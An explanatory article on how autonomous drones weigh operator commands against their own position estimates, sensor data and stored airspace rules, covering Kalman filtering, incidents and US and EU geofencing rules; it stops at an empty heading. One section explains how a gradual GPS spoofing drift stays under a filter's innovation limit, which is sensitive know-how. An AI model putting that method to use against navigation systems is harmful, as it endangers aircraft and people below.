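# How an autonomous drone decides what is safe, and when it should defer to its operator

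## The drone, its operator and what each can know

An autonomous drone is an aircraft with nobody on board whose own computers choose at least some of what it does in flight. Such drones carry parcels, spray crops, survey land, inspect structures and search for missing people. The person who supervises or instructs the drone is its operator, whatever their legal title. The operator's instructions usually fit the drone's own plan, but sometimes the two conflict. The operator may order a descent that the drone's software computes will end in a collision. Or the software may compute that the way is clear, while the operator, who has just heard something on the radio, wants the drone to leave. Whether the drone should then obey depends on what each judgement is based on.

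The word "autonomous" has a loose sense and a strict one. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, use it for an agent that can make decisions on its own, with the functions for assessing a situation and planning on board. A cruise missile is not autonomous in this sense, because people made all its choices before launch. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in the glossary of its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0*, reserves "autonomy" for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control, and calls a system that works without human intervention under specified conditions "advanced automation". A drone that searches a river by itself, but only the stretch its operator marked out, is autonomous by Tessier and Dehais's definition and advanced automation by EASA's. A drone that is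 autonomous only in the loose sense can still come into conflict with its operator, because it makes choices that the operator can object to.

### The parts, and how a decision passes through them

*Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration (2026)* describes a four-rotor research drone with two onboard computers. One is a small flight controller that runs PX4, widely used open-source autopilot software that keeps the drone stable and carries out a planned path. The other runs the software for perception and autonomous control. *ROSflight 2.0* (Moore, Tokumaru and colleagues, 2025) lists a typical set of sensors: an inertial measurement unit (accelerometers and gyroscopes that register motion), a magnetometer that serves as a compass, a barometer for height and a satellite receiver for position. To find obstacles, a drone also needs a sensor such as a camera or a lidar (a laser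 rangefinder).

No sensor gives the drone's position, speed and attitude (its tilt and heading) exactly, so software combines the readings into a state estimate, which is the best current guess of all three with a measure of its uncertainty. ArduPilot, the other large open-source autopilot, does this with a Kalman filter. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes how the filter repeatedly predicts the next state from the inertial readings. Measurements from other sensors, such as a satellite fix, correct the prediction.

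Suppose an operator draws a box around a stretch of river on a laptop, which serves as the ground station, and starts the search. The radio link carries the mission to the drone, where the planner turns it into a series of waypoints. In the fixed-wing design of *ROSplane 2.0* (2025), a path manager receives those waypoints, and further down the chain a controller takes a desired airspeed, altitude and course and works out the throttle and control surface settings. A rotor craft has no such surfaces, so ArduPilot's controllers for position, velocity and attitude end in commands to the motors. ROSplane sends the same state estimate to every module in the chain. This avoids separate estimates, but if the shared one is ten metres out, the planner, path manager and controller all have the same error.

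The lowest part of this chain is very fast. Moore and colleagues ran all the control loops of a rotorcraft at 400 cycles a second, or one new command every 2.5 milliseconds. A person on a radio link can't react that quickly, so the drone keeps itself level without the operator.

A designer can put a safety supervisor between the planner and the autopilot. The supervisor is a simple program that checks planned actions against fixed limits and can block or replace them. It is separate from the planner so that a fault in the planner does not also affect the check. Autopilots also enforce some limits, such as keeping the motors off until the preflight checks pass.

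An operator's command can enter this chain in more than one place. A change to the mission enters at the top and goes through the planner, while commands from a handheld controller enter much lower. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) shows how an operator can switch PX4 into a manual mode mid-mission, taking control from the mission software. In the ROSflight design, a safety pilot standing by with a radio controller can take over the throttle, the attitude or both, and can fly the aircraft even when the companion computer isn't working. In the architecture of *Model-Based Systems Engineering Framework for SysML-Driven Design of Autonomous UAVs* (2026), the perception system sends obstacle information to mission management, which decides whether the drone navigates, hovers, avoids an obstacle or returns home. A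 manual command that enters below mission management may bypass the obstacle data. So a drone that can refuse an order typed at the ground station may be unable to refuse the same order from a handheld controller.

The radio link can fail. Zhang, Furqan and colleagues (2025), in *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems*, reviewed 458 papers and found that network disconnection was the threat mentioned most often, 330 times. That count reflects what researchers worry about, which may not match what causes crashes, but every designer has to plan for a lost link. Designers usually provide a fallback action, such as hovering, returning or landing, for when the drone cannot safely continue. While the link is down, the operator's commands may not reach the drone, so its software has to decide what to do. Chambers and colleagues give an example with two timers. The mission software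 reacts after 20 seconds without a signal and may still rescue the mission. If it doesn't, the autopilot starts its own fallback at 60 seconds.

### Approving and supervising

Human control over a drone takes two main forms. With a human in the loop, the drone proposes each key decision and a person approves it before the drone acts. With a human on the loop, the drone decides and acts, while a person sets the goals, watches and may intervene. In *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) worked with firefighters to define the difference for a system of river-rescue drones. When its vision model finds a likely victim, a drone with few permissions asks a person to confirm the sighting before it starts tracking, while a drone with more permissions starts tracking at once and asks for confirmation as it does so. The operator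 can change these permissions in flight, and might withdraw one if the weather became unlike any in the vision model's training data. A person can therefore be in the loop for some of a drone's decisions and on the loop for others.

If the operator doesn't answer, a drone that needs the operator's approval stops, while one that the operator only supervises carries on.

Regulators are moving towards having people supervise drones rather than fly them. EASA (2026) classifies aviation AI by the human's role. At levels 0 and 1 the software gathers information or helps a person decide; at level 2 it decides and acts under human oversight; at level 3 it may run with limited or no human intervention in real time. In material on its newest draft guidance, EASA describes level 3 operations in which the human may be "remotely present, or not present". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has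 proposed a rule, Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, "flight coordinators" would oversee the aircraft and step in if necessary, and would not need a pilot's certificate. The FAA's reason, given in the preamble quoted in DroneXL's *new faa drone rules part 108 explained* (2025), is that the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease" as the industry relies on technology for safety. The final text was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

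Tessier and Dehais give three reasons for keeping a human operator. Algorithms do only what their designers built them for and cannot cope with unforeseen situations, some decisions must be made by a human, and someone must be able to take over. The first reason has weakened a little as learned systems have come to handle more than their designers listed, but it still applies, and unforeseen situations are common in search and rescue. Tessier and Dehais also explain why a drone should be able to act without its operator. Operators are sometimes busy, absent or on a slow link, and a drone that depends on them for everything cannot act at those times.

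Tessier and Dehais also define three terms that help describe who can overrule whom. For a resource such as control of the flight path, an agent has *access* if it can use the resource, *pre-emptability* if it can take the resource from the other agent whenever it needs to, and a *control guarantee* if, once it has the resource, the other cannot take it back. An operator with a control guarantee can make the drone do anything, while a drone with one can shut the operator out. If both have pre-emptability, neither is sure to prevail and they can take control from one another without end, which Tessier and Dehais call inefficient or even dangerous.

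### What a drone's judgement rests on

Grounding means basing a decision on evidence or a rule that someone can check. A refusal to descend is grounded if it rests on a lidar return eight metres below the aircraft, but not if a low score for "descend" is all anyone can extract from the software. A drone has four possible grounds for a decision.

- Position: the state estimate, which places the drone in the world.
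- Airspace rules: limits stored on board, often as a geofence, a boundary in data that the drone warns about or will not cross.
- Sensed obstacles: what lidar, cameras and receivers pick up during the flight.
- Prior experience: what the drone brings to the flight, such as trained networks, stored maps and records of earlier flights.

These four appear, under other names, in working designs. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that tests an operator's request before it moves. The drone's confidence in its own location and in its terrain model must each reach a set minimum. Its data on neighbouring drones must be no older than a set limit. The predicted path must keep its distance from the ground and from other drones, and a geofence can shrink the space in which the drone may manoeuvre. If any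 of the confidence conditions fails, the drone blocks the manoeuvre.

Such tests measure how confident the software is, so a two-year-old terrain model that reports high confidence will pass even if the terrain has changed since the model was made.

The drone's grounds for its judgments also depend on one another. A geofence is a line on the earth, so a drone that is wrong about its own position will also misjudge how far it is from the fence, or from anything on a stored map. A lidar return gives the distance from the drone to an object, even when the drone doesn't know where either is on the map. When two grounds disagree, it helps to check which of them depends on the position estimate.

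An operator's order is none of the four. It may carry better information than all of them, but the drone has no sensor to check it, and the operator may be wrong. Nelson and colleagues list limited visibility, lost spatial awareness, distraction and recklessness among the causes of bad commands. Designers often don't account for operator error. Tessier and Dehais observe that research on shared control tends to treat the operator as infallible and to have the machine rely on the operator when its own methods fail.

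### What each side knows better

The drone has better information than its operator about its own motion and nearby obstacles. It measures its tilt and speed many times a second, and it measures the distance to a branch that the operator, two hundred metres away, sees only as part of a tree. Its monitoring also doesn't lapse through boredom, as a person's can.

The operator draws on a wider range of information than the drone, from different sources. Agrawal and colleagues list what people at a rescue use: what they see and hear for themselves, the weather, radio conversations with responders on the scene, and the system's screen. An incident commander may know that a helicopter is coming minutes before any receiver could pick it up. Someone watching the video may judge that the person in the river has a safe hold on a rock and doesn't need a float. Local crews know where a river tends to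 trap swimmers and what has changed since the survey team made the map.

The purpose of a flight can also make a sensible safety rule the wrong one to follow. A drone with a low battery normally flies home. If a sailor were lost overboard with no other help nearby, the planners behind Agrawal and colleagues' system would switch that rule off so that a drone built to float could land on the water and serve as a beacon. The battery reading alone could not justify that decision. An operator might still have reasons to switch the rule back on. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration (2025)* likewise treats search and rescue with several drones as work that requires human supervision and control, although it tests software that advises the human.

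What the operator knows often comes from the drone, so agreement between them counts for less than it would if their knowledge were independent. The drones in Agrawal and colleagues' system send their own satellite coordinates and altitude to the operator's display. An operator who sees the drone's icon clear of a power line on the map has learned only the drone's estimate of its position. Satellite errors, magnetic fields and drift can make that estimate wrong, and an operator who relies on it will be wrong too. Checking the estimate requires another source, such as the operator's own eyes, a responder under the aircraft, or the video relay that *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes as a help to pilots whose drone is out of sight. The video still depends on the same radio link as the drone's other data.

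An operator watching a screen can also miss a change in how the drone is flying. Chambers and colleagues recount a 2020 accident in which unreliable satellite and compass signals made a drone switch automatically from a mode that holds its position to one that holds only its attitude. The operator did not notice at first and kept flying an aircraft that no longer behaved as expected, then lost control, and the drone crashed.

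### A search-and-rescue drone in three cases

A drone of the kind Agrawal and colleagues describe might search along a river for a missing person. It has a camera, a lidar, a stored map and a radio link to an operator who cannot always see it.

The drone is holding its camera on what may be a person in the water when its operator hears over the radio that a helicopter is coming in low, and orders the drone away. The drone hasn't detected a helicopter, but one could still be there. Many drones would find other aircraft by listening for ADS-B, a broadcast in which an aircraft gives its own position, and would miss any aircraft that doesn't broadcast. The FAA's proposal would have drones yield to all crewed aircraft that do. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* notes that the agency had considered making the broadcast compulsory at low altitude, and the FAA's *Normalizing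 Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* reopened comments on how aircraft should make themselves detectable. In July 2026 a drone reportedly hit a police helicopter at a brush fire in Los Angeles and forced an emergency landing (ABC7 Los Angeles, *LAPD helicopter makes emergency landing after being hit by drone*, 2026). A crew could die if the operator is right and the drone stays, but the searchers may lose the person they came for if the operator misheard and the drone leaves.

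Further down the river, the operator sees a scrap of colour on the bank and orders the drone to descend for a closer look. The drone's lidar detects a thin line across its path, which its software classifies as a cable. The map shows no cable there, and the operator's video shows only grey water. The line may be a wire that would bring the aircraft down on whoever is lying below, or it may be a wet twig.

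At the next bend, the drone refuses to descend because its map shows a radio mast. The operator replies that a crew took the mast down last year. In the dusk and mist, the camera and lidar can't confirm from this distance whether it is still there, and hovering uses battery. The operator could be right, since maps go out of date and local people know about such changes. But the operator may be thinking of a different mast, or may have identified the spot from a screen that shows the drone's own estimate of its position. If that estimate is wrong, the drone isn't where either of them thinks it is.

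## Knowing where it is

A drone works out its position by dead reckoning, which means adding its movement to its last known position. The software removes the pull of gravity from the accelerometer readings, sums them to get a velocity, and sums the velocities to get a position. The filter in PX4 needs these inertial readings at least 100 times a second.

The software sums acceleration to get velocity, then sums velocity to get position, so small errors grow fast. If an accelerometer reads too high by 0.02 metres per second squared, about a five-hundredth of gravity, the estimated position is off by 1 metre after ten seconds and 36 metres after a minute. Other sensors have to keep correcting the estimate.

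The satellite receiver gives velocity as well as position. The barometer's height reading drifts with the weather and with its own temperature. A range finder measures the distance to the ground below, which changes whenever the ground's height does. A downward camera gives speed through optical flow, in which the software measures how far the image shifts between frames, but it needs the drone's height to convert that shift into metres per second. Some of these sensors depend on each other. PX4 estimates the barometer's drift by comparing its reading with the satellite height, so the corrected reading is a weaker check on the satellite height than it seems.

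### Weighing a prediction against a measurement

ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* describes how a Kalman filter uses a new measurement to correct a position predicted from inertial data. The filter subtracts the predicted position from the measured one to get a difference called the innovation. It then moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement, by an amount that depends on the uncertainty of both the prediction and the measurement.

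Take a single direction, east to west. Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation (the typical size of its error) of 2 m, and the satellite fix has one of 1.5 m. The filter moves the estimate by this fraction of the innovation:

2² / (2² + 1.5²) = 4 / 6.25 = 0.64

If the satellite fix lies 5 m east of the prediction, the estimate moves 3.2 m east. Its new standard deviation is 1.2 m, smaller than that of the prediction or the fix alone. If the fix were poor, with a standard deviation of 6 m, the estimate would move only a tenth of the distance to it, or half a metre.

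A position fix also corrects quantities that the receiver didn't measure, because the filter tracks how their errors correlate with errors in position. ArduPilot lists velocity, angles and gyroscope bias among these quantities. A false fix can therefore disturb the drone's estimate of its tilt as well as its position.

The filter's estimates depend on accurate error figures. Designers set some of these figures in advance, and if they set them too low, the filter will calculate a small uncertainty around a wrong position.

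### The test for implausible measurements

Before the filter uses a measurement, it checks the size of the innovation. Independent errors combine by their squares, so with the figures above the innovation should have a standard deviation of

√(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 m

Suppose the designer sets the limit at 3 standard deviations, or 7.5 m. A fix 10 m from the prediction is 4 standard deviations out, so the filter discards it. If the errors follow a bell curve, a good receiver will exceed the limit by chance about once in 370 fixes. Losing one good fix matters little, because another arrives a fraction of a second later.

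The filter can miss an error that grows slowly. Suppose the satellite position falsely drifts east by 0.5 m at each update. The first false fix is 0.2 standard deviations from the prediction, so the filter accepts it and moves the estimate 64% of the way towards it. The next prediction starts from the wrong point. If the uncertainties stay the same, the innovation levels off at 0.78 m, about 0.3 standard deviations. After 100 updates, the satellite position is off by 50 m, the estimate is within half a metre of it, and no fix has come near the limit. The accelerometers can't rule out such a drift because they measure only changes in speed.

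If the drone is meant to hover, the autopilot will fly it west to cancel an eastward drift that isn't happening. The drone moves 50 m while its icon on the operator's map stays still.

The filter's health readings wouldn't help much either. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, the log records a test ratio for each sensor. The filter uses a measurement if its ratio is below 1 and rejects it if the ratio is above 1, and good sensors typically stay below 0.3. If we treat the ratio as simply the distance divided by the limit, the 10 m jump has a ratio of 1.33. The false drift never gets much above 0.1, so the receiver would appear to be working well.

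### Jamming, spoofing and reflections

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that navigation satellites use. Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby jammer can drown them out. Software can usually detect this, because the receiver loses satellites or its accuracy falls. By default, PX4 starts using satellite data only after its quality checks have passed for ten seconds. Among other things, the receiver must have at least six satellites and report a horizontal error under 3 m. An ordinary receiver might have 14 satellites and an error of 0.8 m.

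Spoofing is harder to detect. A spoofer transmits counterfeit satellite signals, and the receiver computes a false position from them. The receiver may still report plenty of satellites and a small estimated error, since it derives both figures from the counterfeit signals. If the false position starts far from the true one, the jump will fail the innovation test. A careful spoofer can avoid this by starting the false position at the true one and moving it away slowly, as in the half-metre example.

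Buildings can produce a false position even without an attacker. A satellite signal that bounces off a wall takes longer to arrive than a direct one, so the receiver overestimates its distance from the satellite. PX4's documentation lists nearby tall buildings among the things to check when satellite accuracy is poor. Steep rock above a river could have the same effect. The error can persist while the drone hovers in one spot, in which case averaging more fixes won't remove it.

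Spare equipment protects against some of these faults. PX4 can run several copies of its filter, each with a different pairing of inertial sensor and compass, and select the most consistent copy. This will catch a stuck gyroscope. With two satellite receivers, PX4 uses one at a time and switches if that one fails or its fix degrades. But two receivers on one aircraft pick up the same counterfeit signals, so the second is little use against spoofing.

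### Deciding which side is wrong

A large innovation means that the prediction and the measurement disagree, and either could be wrong. In *EKF2 Innovation Rejection*, a user on PX4's forum raised a case where the prediction is wrong. Satellite fixes stop for ten seconds, the prediction drifts, and the filter then rejects the first good fix because it is too far from the bad prediction.

The filter's uncertainty grows during an outage, which partly deals with this. If the prediction's standard deviation rises from 2 m to 10 m, the limit widens from 7.5 m to about 30 m, and a fix 20 m away will pass whether or not it is correct.

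Designers also stop the filter from rejecting satellite data indefinitely. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the filter resets its position to the satellite position if a satellite glitch lasts long enough, usually about seven seconds. The filter could therefore reject the 10 m jump, then adopt the new position about seven seconds later. Designers can make the filter tolerate a larger error before it resets, but then faults in the compass or inertial sensors can also push the estimate further off before satellite data corrects it.

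PX4 has two modes for handling satellite navigation. The default mode is designed for satellite navigation that is generally reliable, and resets the drone's estimated position to the satellite position when the drone has no other source of horizontal position. The dead-reckoning mode is designed for flights where satellite navigation may be lost permanently, and does not reset the estimate while the drone has another source of position or velocity. If someone switches satellite data back on in mid-flight and the data are false, the default mode can move the estimate to the false position, which the documentation calls "potentially dangerous". If the data are good but the drone has drifted a long way, the dead-reckoning mode labels the good data as faulty.

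In *EKF3*, a thread on ArduPilot's forum, a user describes a drone that flew steadily on camera-based positioning while satellite navigation was out. When the satellite fix came back, it was about 300 m wrong, and the filter's position estimate jumped to it anyway. This is one user's account, and the user was feeding the camera data to the autopilot in a GPS-like form, which may have contributed.

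At start-up the filter has no earlier estimate to compare with, so it can't detect a false fix. PX4 leaves this case to the operator, who should notice that the drone is in the wrong place on the map, switch satellite data off and enter the right position by hand. This relies on the operator knowing the drone's position better than the filter can estimate it, but there is no obvious alternative.

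### Flying without satellites

A drone that has lost satellite navigation can slow the growth of its position error by measuring its speed. If the measured speed is wrong by a steady 0.1 m per second, the position is 6 m out after a minute, compared with 36 m for the accelerometer error above. A fixed-wing drone can use its airspeed and the filter's wind estimate. In PX4 this doesn't work for rotorcraft, which have to rely on a camera or something similar.

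Speed measurements only slow the drift. To remove it, the drone needs to measure its position relative to the ground, for example with software that matches camera images to stored aerial photographs. The accuracy of that position then depends on the quality of the photographs and the match.

Optical flow needs visible detail. Still water, fresh snow and fog have very little, and PX4 ignores the camera's speed readings when the sensor's quality score is below a minimum. Flowing water is more dangerous for a river search because the software can track ripples and foam, which move with the current. A drone that holds still relative to the foam is drifting downstream, and the quality score may stay high the whole time.

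Range finders have a similar weakness. When a drone climbs a hillside at a constant height above the slope, the range reading stays the same while the accelerometers register a climb. PX4's consistency check may then reject a range finder that is working correctly. Over trees, the readings can be too noisy for the drone to hold its height well.

### The Vivid Sydney drone show

On 25 May 2026, 89 drones came down during a Vivid Sydney festival light show over Cockle Bay. Eighty-three landed in the water and six on a boardwalk, with no reported injuries, according to Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026).

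Skymagic, the company that flew the show, blamed "an unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment" after take-off (quoted in DroneXL, 2026). It said the change had made the fleet's positions less accurate, and stressed that nobody had caused the interference deliberately. It also said that some drones had made failsafe landings "in response to compromised positional accuracy" (quoted in LBC, 2026). This explanation comes from the company, not from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2026), which opened an investigation. It leaves open whether the interference affected the satellite signals or some other radio signal used for positioning.

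If Skymagic is right, the software detected that its position data had become unreliable and took its fallback action. Landing on the spot makes sense then, because a drone needs to know its position to fly home. An earlier ATSB report, on an accident with suspected radio interference at a crowded event, describes the same choice. On losing its control signal, that drone would have returned to its starting point if it had valid GPS, and otherwise held its position and descended slowly.

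How safe it is for a drone to land on the spot depends on what is below it. Most of the Sydney drones were over water, which destroyed equipment but kept them away from the crowd. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts point out in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that the safest landing site isn't always the nearest. But a drone that has lost its position can't use a map to pick a better site. The pilots kept the losses from growing. According to Boing Boing's *Vivid Sydney’s drone show became a drone rainstorm*, they stopped the show, held the remaining drones in place and brought the unaffected ones back.

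### Amazon's MK30 test crashes

Unlike the Sydney drones, the two Amazon MK30 delivery drones that crashed at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024 did not detect that something was wrong. Their software had accepted a false altitude and computed that they were already on the ground. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg report, the first drone was coming in to land when it cut power to all six propellers 217 feet (66 m) above the ground. Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet.

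The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause of one of the two crashes as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB record. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the drones' lidar easier for rain to confuse, but the NTSB's final report found that there was no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. This section therefore attributes the crash to the software update without assuming that rain played a part.

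Bloomberg also reported that the previous model, the MK27, had two backup sensors, metal switches on its underside that closed on touchdown. One person familiar with the design said the software accepted a landing only if two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, and three people told Bloomberg that such a backup might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found other ways to do what the switches did.

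The engineering argument for a switch is sound, whoever is right about the MK30. A switch that closes under the drone's weight doesn't depend on the altitude software, so it still works after a bad update to that software. A second drone running the same update doesn't provide an independent check, as the second crash showed.

Anyone standing on the range could have seen that the drones were still in the air, but would not have had time to act on it, because an object dropped from 66 m reaches the ground in less than four seconds.

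### What an uncertain position does to an objection

Suppose the operator orders a descent that would pass 12 m from a mast on the drone's map. If the standard deviation of the drone's position error is 1.2 m, the mast is ten standard deviations away, and the drone has little reason to object based on the map. It would have a very good reason if the planned path ran straight through the mast. If the uncertainty grows to 10 m, the path that seemed clear might hit the mast, and the one that seemed to hit it might miss by 20 m. The drone then has weaker grounds for objecting to the path through the mast, but it is also less sure that anywhere else nearby is safe.

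So an uncertain position is a poor reason for the drone to obey its operator, but the drone should stop treating the map as decisive and look for evidence that doesn't depend on knowing its position, such as a lidar return.

An operator who can see the drone also has evidence of that kind. In the spoofing example, an operator on the bank would see the drone slide 50 m west past the trees. If the operator were indoors reading telemetry, the drone's icon would appear not to have moved, and they could only repeat the drone's own position estimate back to it.

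An operator 200 metres from a drone can tell which side of a river it is on and whether it is drifting across their view, but is much worse at judging its distance. They can correct a 50-metre position error, but probably can't tell whether the drone is three metres from a wire or eight.

The operator also has to act on what they see. In July 2023 a pilot launched 500 drones for a show at Melbourne's Docklands and soon noticed, both by eye and from errors on the ground station, that several were out of position. ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) records that more than 400 of them were lost in the accident.

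When the drone refuses to descend at the bend in the river because of a mast that the operator says is gone, it is worth checking the drone's position before asking whether the mast is still there. An operator who can see the aircraft can say which bank it is over and what it is next to. If that matches the drone's position on the map, they can move on to whether the mast is still standing. If it doesn't, the mast may be somewhere else.

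## Airspace rules the drone can read

No sensor can detect an airspace restriction the way lidar can detect an unmapped mast, because a restriction is only an authority's decision about a volume of air. The drone has to compare its estimated position with a stored copy of that decision, and either the estimate or the copy can be wrong.

### From a legal text to a record

The FAA (2026) has proposed a new kind of drone-only restriction over fixed sites such as chemical plants, power stations and state prisons. The proposal covers nearly all the information a drone would have to store. A chemical plant with a 310-foot smokestack can serve as an example.

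| Part of the record | What the proposal allows | The plant's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon | One or more areas, all within the site's property line | Corners of the plant's grounds |
| Ceiling | 400 feet above the ground, or more if a structure on the site is taller than 300 feet | 450 feet |
| Active time | All year, or up to 290 consecutive days a year, always 24 hours a day | All year |
| Expiry | At most five years after the start, unless the FAA renews it | A date |
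| Source | A legal description in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal | Publication reference and site number |

The 450-foot ceiling is the height of the smokestack plus 100 feet, rounded up to the next 50 feet. It applies across the whole site, even over the car park, because the FAA wants a restriction that people can easily understand.

Software can still get the ceiling wrong. The FAA measures it from the ground, while a drone often measures its height from where it took off. If the drone takes off from a river bank 100 feet lower than the plant, then when it reads 500 feet over the plant, it is only 400 feet above the ground there and still inside the restriction. So the software needs a terrain map as well as the polygon.

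Several parties have to copy the record before it reaches a drone. The FAA would publish the legal description and show the restriction on a public website. A manufacturer or data company would then convert it, and the operator would load the result. For the publishing step, EU Regulation 2019/947 requires member states that set up drone zones to publish them, with their period of validity, in a common digital format.

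### Testing a planned path

Software can test whether a point is inside a polygon by drawing a straight line outwards from the point and counting how many edges it crosses. An odd number means the point is inside. A leg between two lawful waypoints can still cut across a corner of the polygon, so the software also checks each leg against each edge. A leg breaks the restriction only if it enters the polygon below the ceiling while the restriction is active. If the plan relies on getting through before a restriction starts, a headwind can delay the drone and make the flight unlawful.

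The path also needs some room for error. Suppose a rotorcraft flies straight at a boundary at 12 metres per second. Its software takes half a second to react, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The drone covers 6 m before it starts to brake and 12² / (2 × 4) = 18 m while braking. If its position estimate has a standard deviation of 1.2 m, a designer might allow three times that, or 3.6 m:

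margin = 6 + 18 + 3.6 = 27.6 m

At 2 metres per second, the same calculation gives 5.1 m. If the standard deviation grows to 10 m, the margin at the higher speed becomes 54 m. A tailwind increases the margin. A fixed-wing drone can't stop, so it has to turn away. At 20 metres per second and a 30-degree bank, the turn has a radius of about 70 m.

Only speed towards the boundary affects the stopping distance. The FAA intends to keep flight corridors open between neighbouring sites where it can. If a corridor were 50 m wide, software that always applied the full 27.6 m margin on both sides would keep the drone out. A drone flying along the middle has 25 m on each side and hardly any speed towards either boundary, so it could go through.

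The margin is an engineering choice and not part of the law. If the operator orders a close look at a pylon 10 m outside the legal boundary, the order is lawful, and the drone can carry it out by slowing down. The drone should tell the operator whether the planned path crosses the boundary or only the margin, because a message that just read "restricted area" would wrongly suggest that the order was unlawful.

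### Warning, blocking and unlocking

When a path fails the test, the drone can warn its operator, block the flight, or block it until the operator proves they have permission.

EU Regulation 2019/945 requires drones with class labels C1 to C3, which can weigh up to 25 kilograms, to have a "geo-awareness" function that warns the operator of a possible airspace breach. The function must also warn them when the drone's positioning is too poor for it to work properly, and the operator must be able to load and update the zone data. A manufacturer may add a function that keeps the drone out of a zone, as long as it doesn't make the flight less safe. That condition matters if a restriction comes into force around a drone already in the air. It would usually be better for the drone to leave by the shortest safe route, because landing at once would put it down inside the restricted zone.

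A warning has to come early enough for the operator to act on it. If the operator needs ten seconds to read and answer it, a drone flying at 12 metres per second will cover 120 metres before the answer arrives. With the margin added, the warning has to appear about 150 metres from the boundary. An operator who is supervising several drones may not answer at all, so a drone that plans its own route needs a rule for unanswered warnings. The cautious choice is to wait outside the boundary.

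A block doesn't depend on the operator paying attention, but it also enforces every mistake in the data. DJI, the Chinese company that is the world's largest drone maker, blocked its drones from entering no-fly zones but dealt with this problem by letting users with verified accounts temporarily unlock some zones or authorise their own flights there (Fortune, 2015). A verified account helps establish who the operator is, but it doesn't show that any authority has approved the flight.

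The authority could provide better proof of permission by issuing it as a digitally signed file that lists the area, ceiling, times and the drone's serial number. The drone could check the signature against a key stored on board, even with no data link, and reject a file that someone had altered. It couldn't tell offline whether the authority had since withdrawn the permission, so the files would need to expire quickly.

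### DJI drops its no-fly zones

On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing the no-fly zones on most of its US drones with "Enhanced Warning Zones". Its apps now showed the FAA's airspace data and alerted operators near controlled airspace, but let them decide whether to fly. DJI had started making the same change in the UK and several EU countries a year earlier.

DJI argued that the old system caused needless delays. An operator could get instant FAA approval through LAANC, an automated system, to fly near an airport, but then have to apply to DJI for an unlocking licence and wait for a manual review. Public safety agencies doing lifesaving work faced the same wait. DJI's airport zones also followed an international standard that didn't always match the FAA's maps. The company pointed out that regulators hold the operator responsible and had not made geofencing compulsory in over a decade.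 It denied any political motive and said there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe, though it gave no figures.

DJI also said the system had always been an educational tool, not an enforcement tool. This is hard to reconcile with its 2015 statement, quoted by Fortune, that its drones would "by default, not fly into or take off in" sensitive places.

The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) pointed out that pilots can bypass the new warning. It cited a recent collision between an unauthorised DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft as a reason to doubt that all pilots can follow the rules. The collision is weak evidence against the change, because it happened on 9 January, four days before the update, and the older system didn't prevent it.

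The critics are right that a warning won't stop someone who intends to ignore it. How much this matters depends on how many people would do that. The FAA believes that most operators who put fixed sites at risk don't realise it and would change their behaviour if they did, so a warning should be enough for them.

The delays DJI complained about came mostly from its own manual review. If its drones could have checked LAANC approvals directly, DJI could have kept the block without the delays.

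In 2026, US regulators still let manufacturers decide whether to geofence their drones. The FAA's May proposal describes its new restriction as a "virtual no trespassing sign". The restriction would not itself create a geofence, but manufacturers could use the public database to build one.

### The proposal for fixed sites

Congress told the FAA in July 2016 to set up a process for these restrictions, and the agency published its proposal on 6 May 2026. After receiving almost 500 comments (DRONELIFE, 2026), it extended the comment deadline from 6 July to 5 August (FAA, 2026). It had not issued a final rule by early December. After comments closed, the Tactien Group said in *preparing critical infrastructure operators for section 2209* (Unmanned Systems Technology) that a final rule might be six to twelve months away "at best".

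Government agencies identified about 125,000 sites that might qualify for an airspace restriction, although the FAA's cost estimate assumes that only a little over 9,000 will obtain one. Industry groups dispute the eligibility thresholds. It is also unclear what equipment a site would need to receive Remote ID, the radio signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and location.

Many drones could still enter airspace under a standard restriction. Certificated commercial pilots, delivery companies, crop sprayers and public agencies could enter if their drones broadcast Remote ID and they notified the FAA and the site. They would have to cross as quickly as practicable, but the site's manager could not refuse them. Operators flying under Part 108 could enter too, once the FAA issues that rule, which Ryan reports is due by 7 December. Sites facing a credible threat could get a stricter "special"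 restriction, under which most outside operators would need permission from the responsible agency as well as approval from the FAA.

So the drone can't determine from the polygon alone whether it may enter. A certificated pilot inspecting the plant's smokestack could fly in the plant's airspace, but a hobbyist couldn't. A drone that blocked both would be stricter than the rule. To apply the rule, its software would need the operator's certificate and a record of the notice, and it would have to confirm that Remote ID was working.

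### What the stored rules miss

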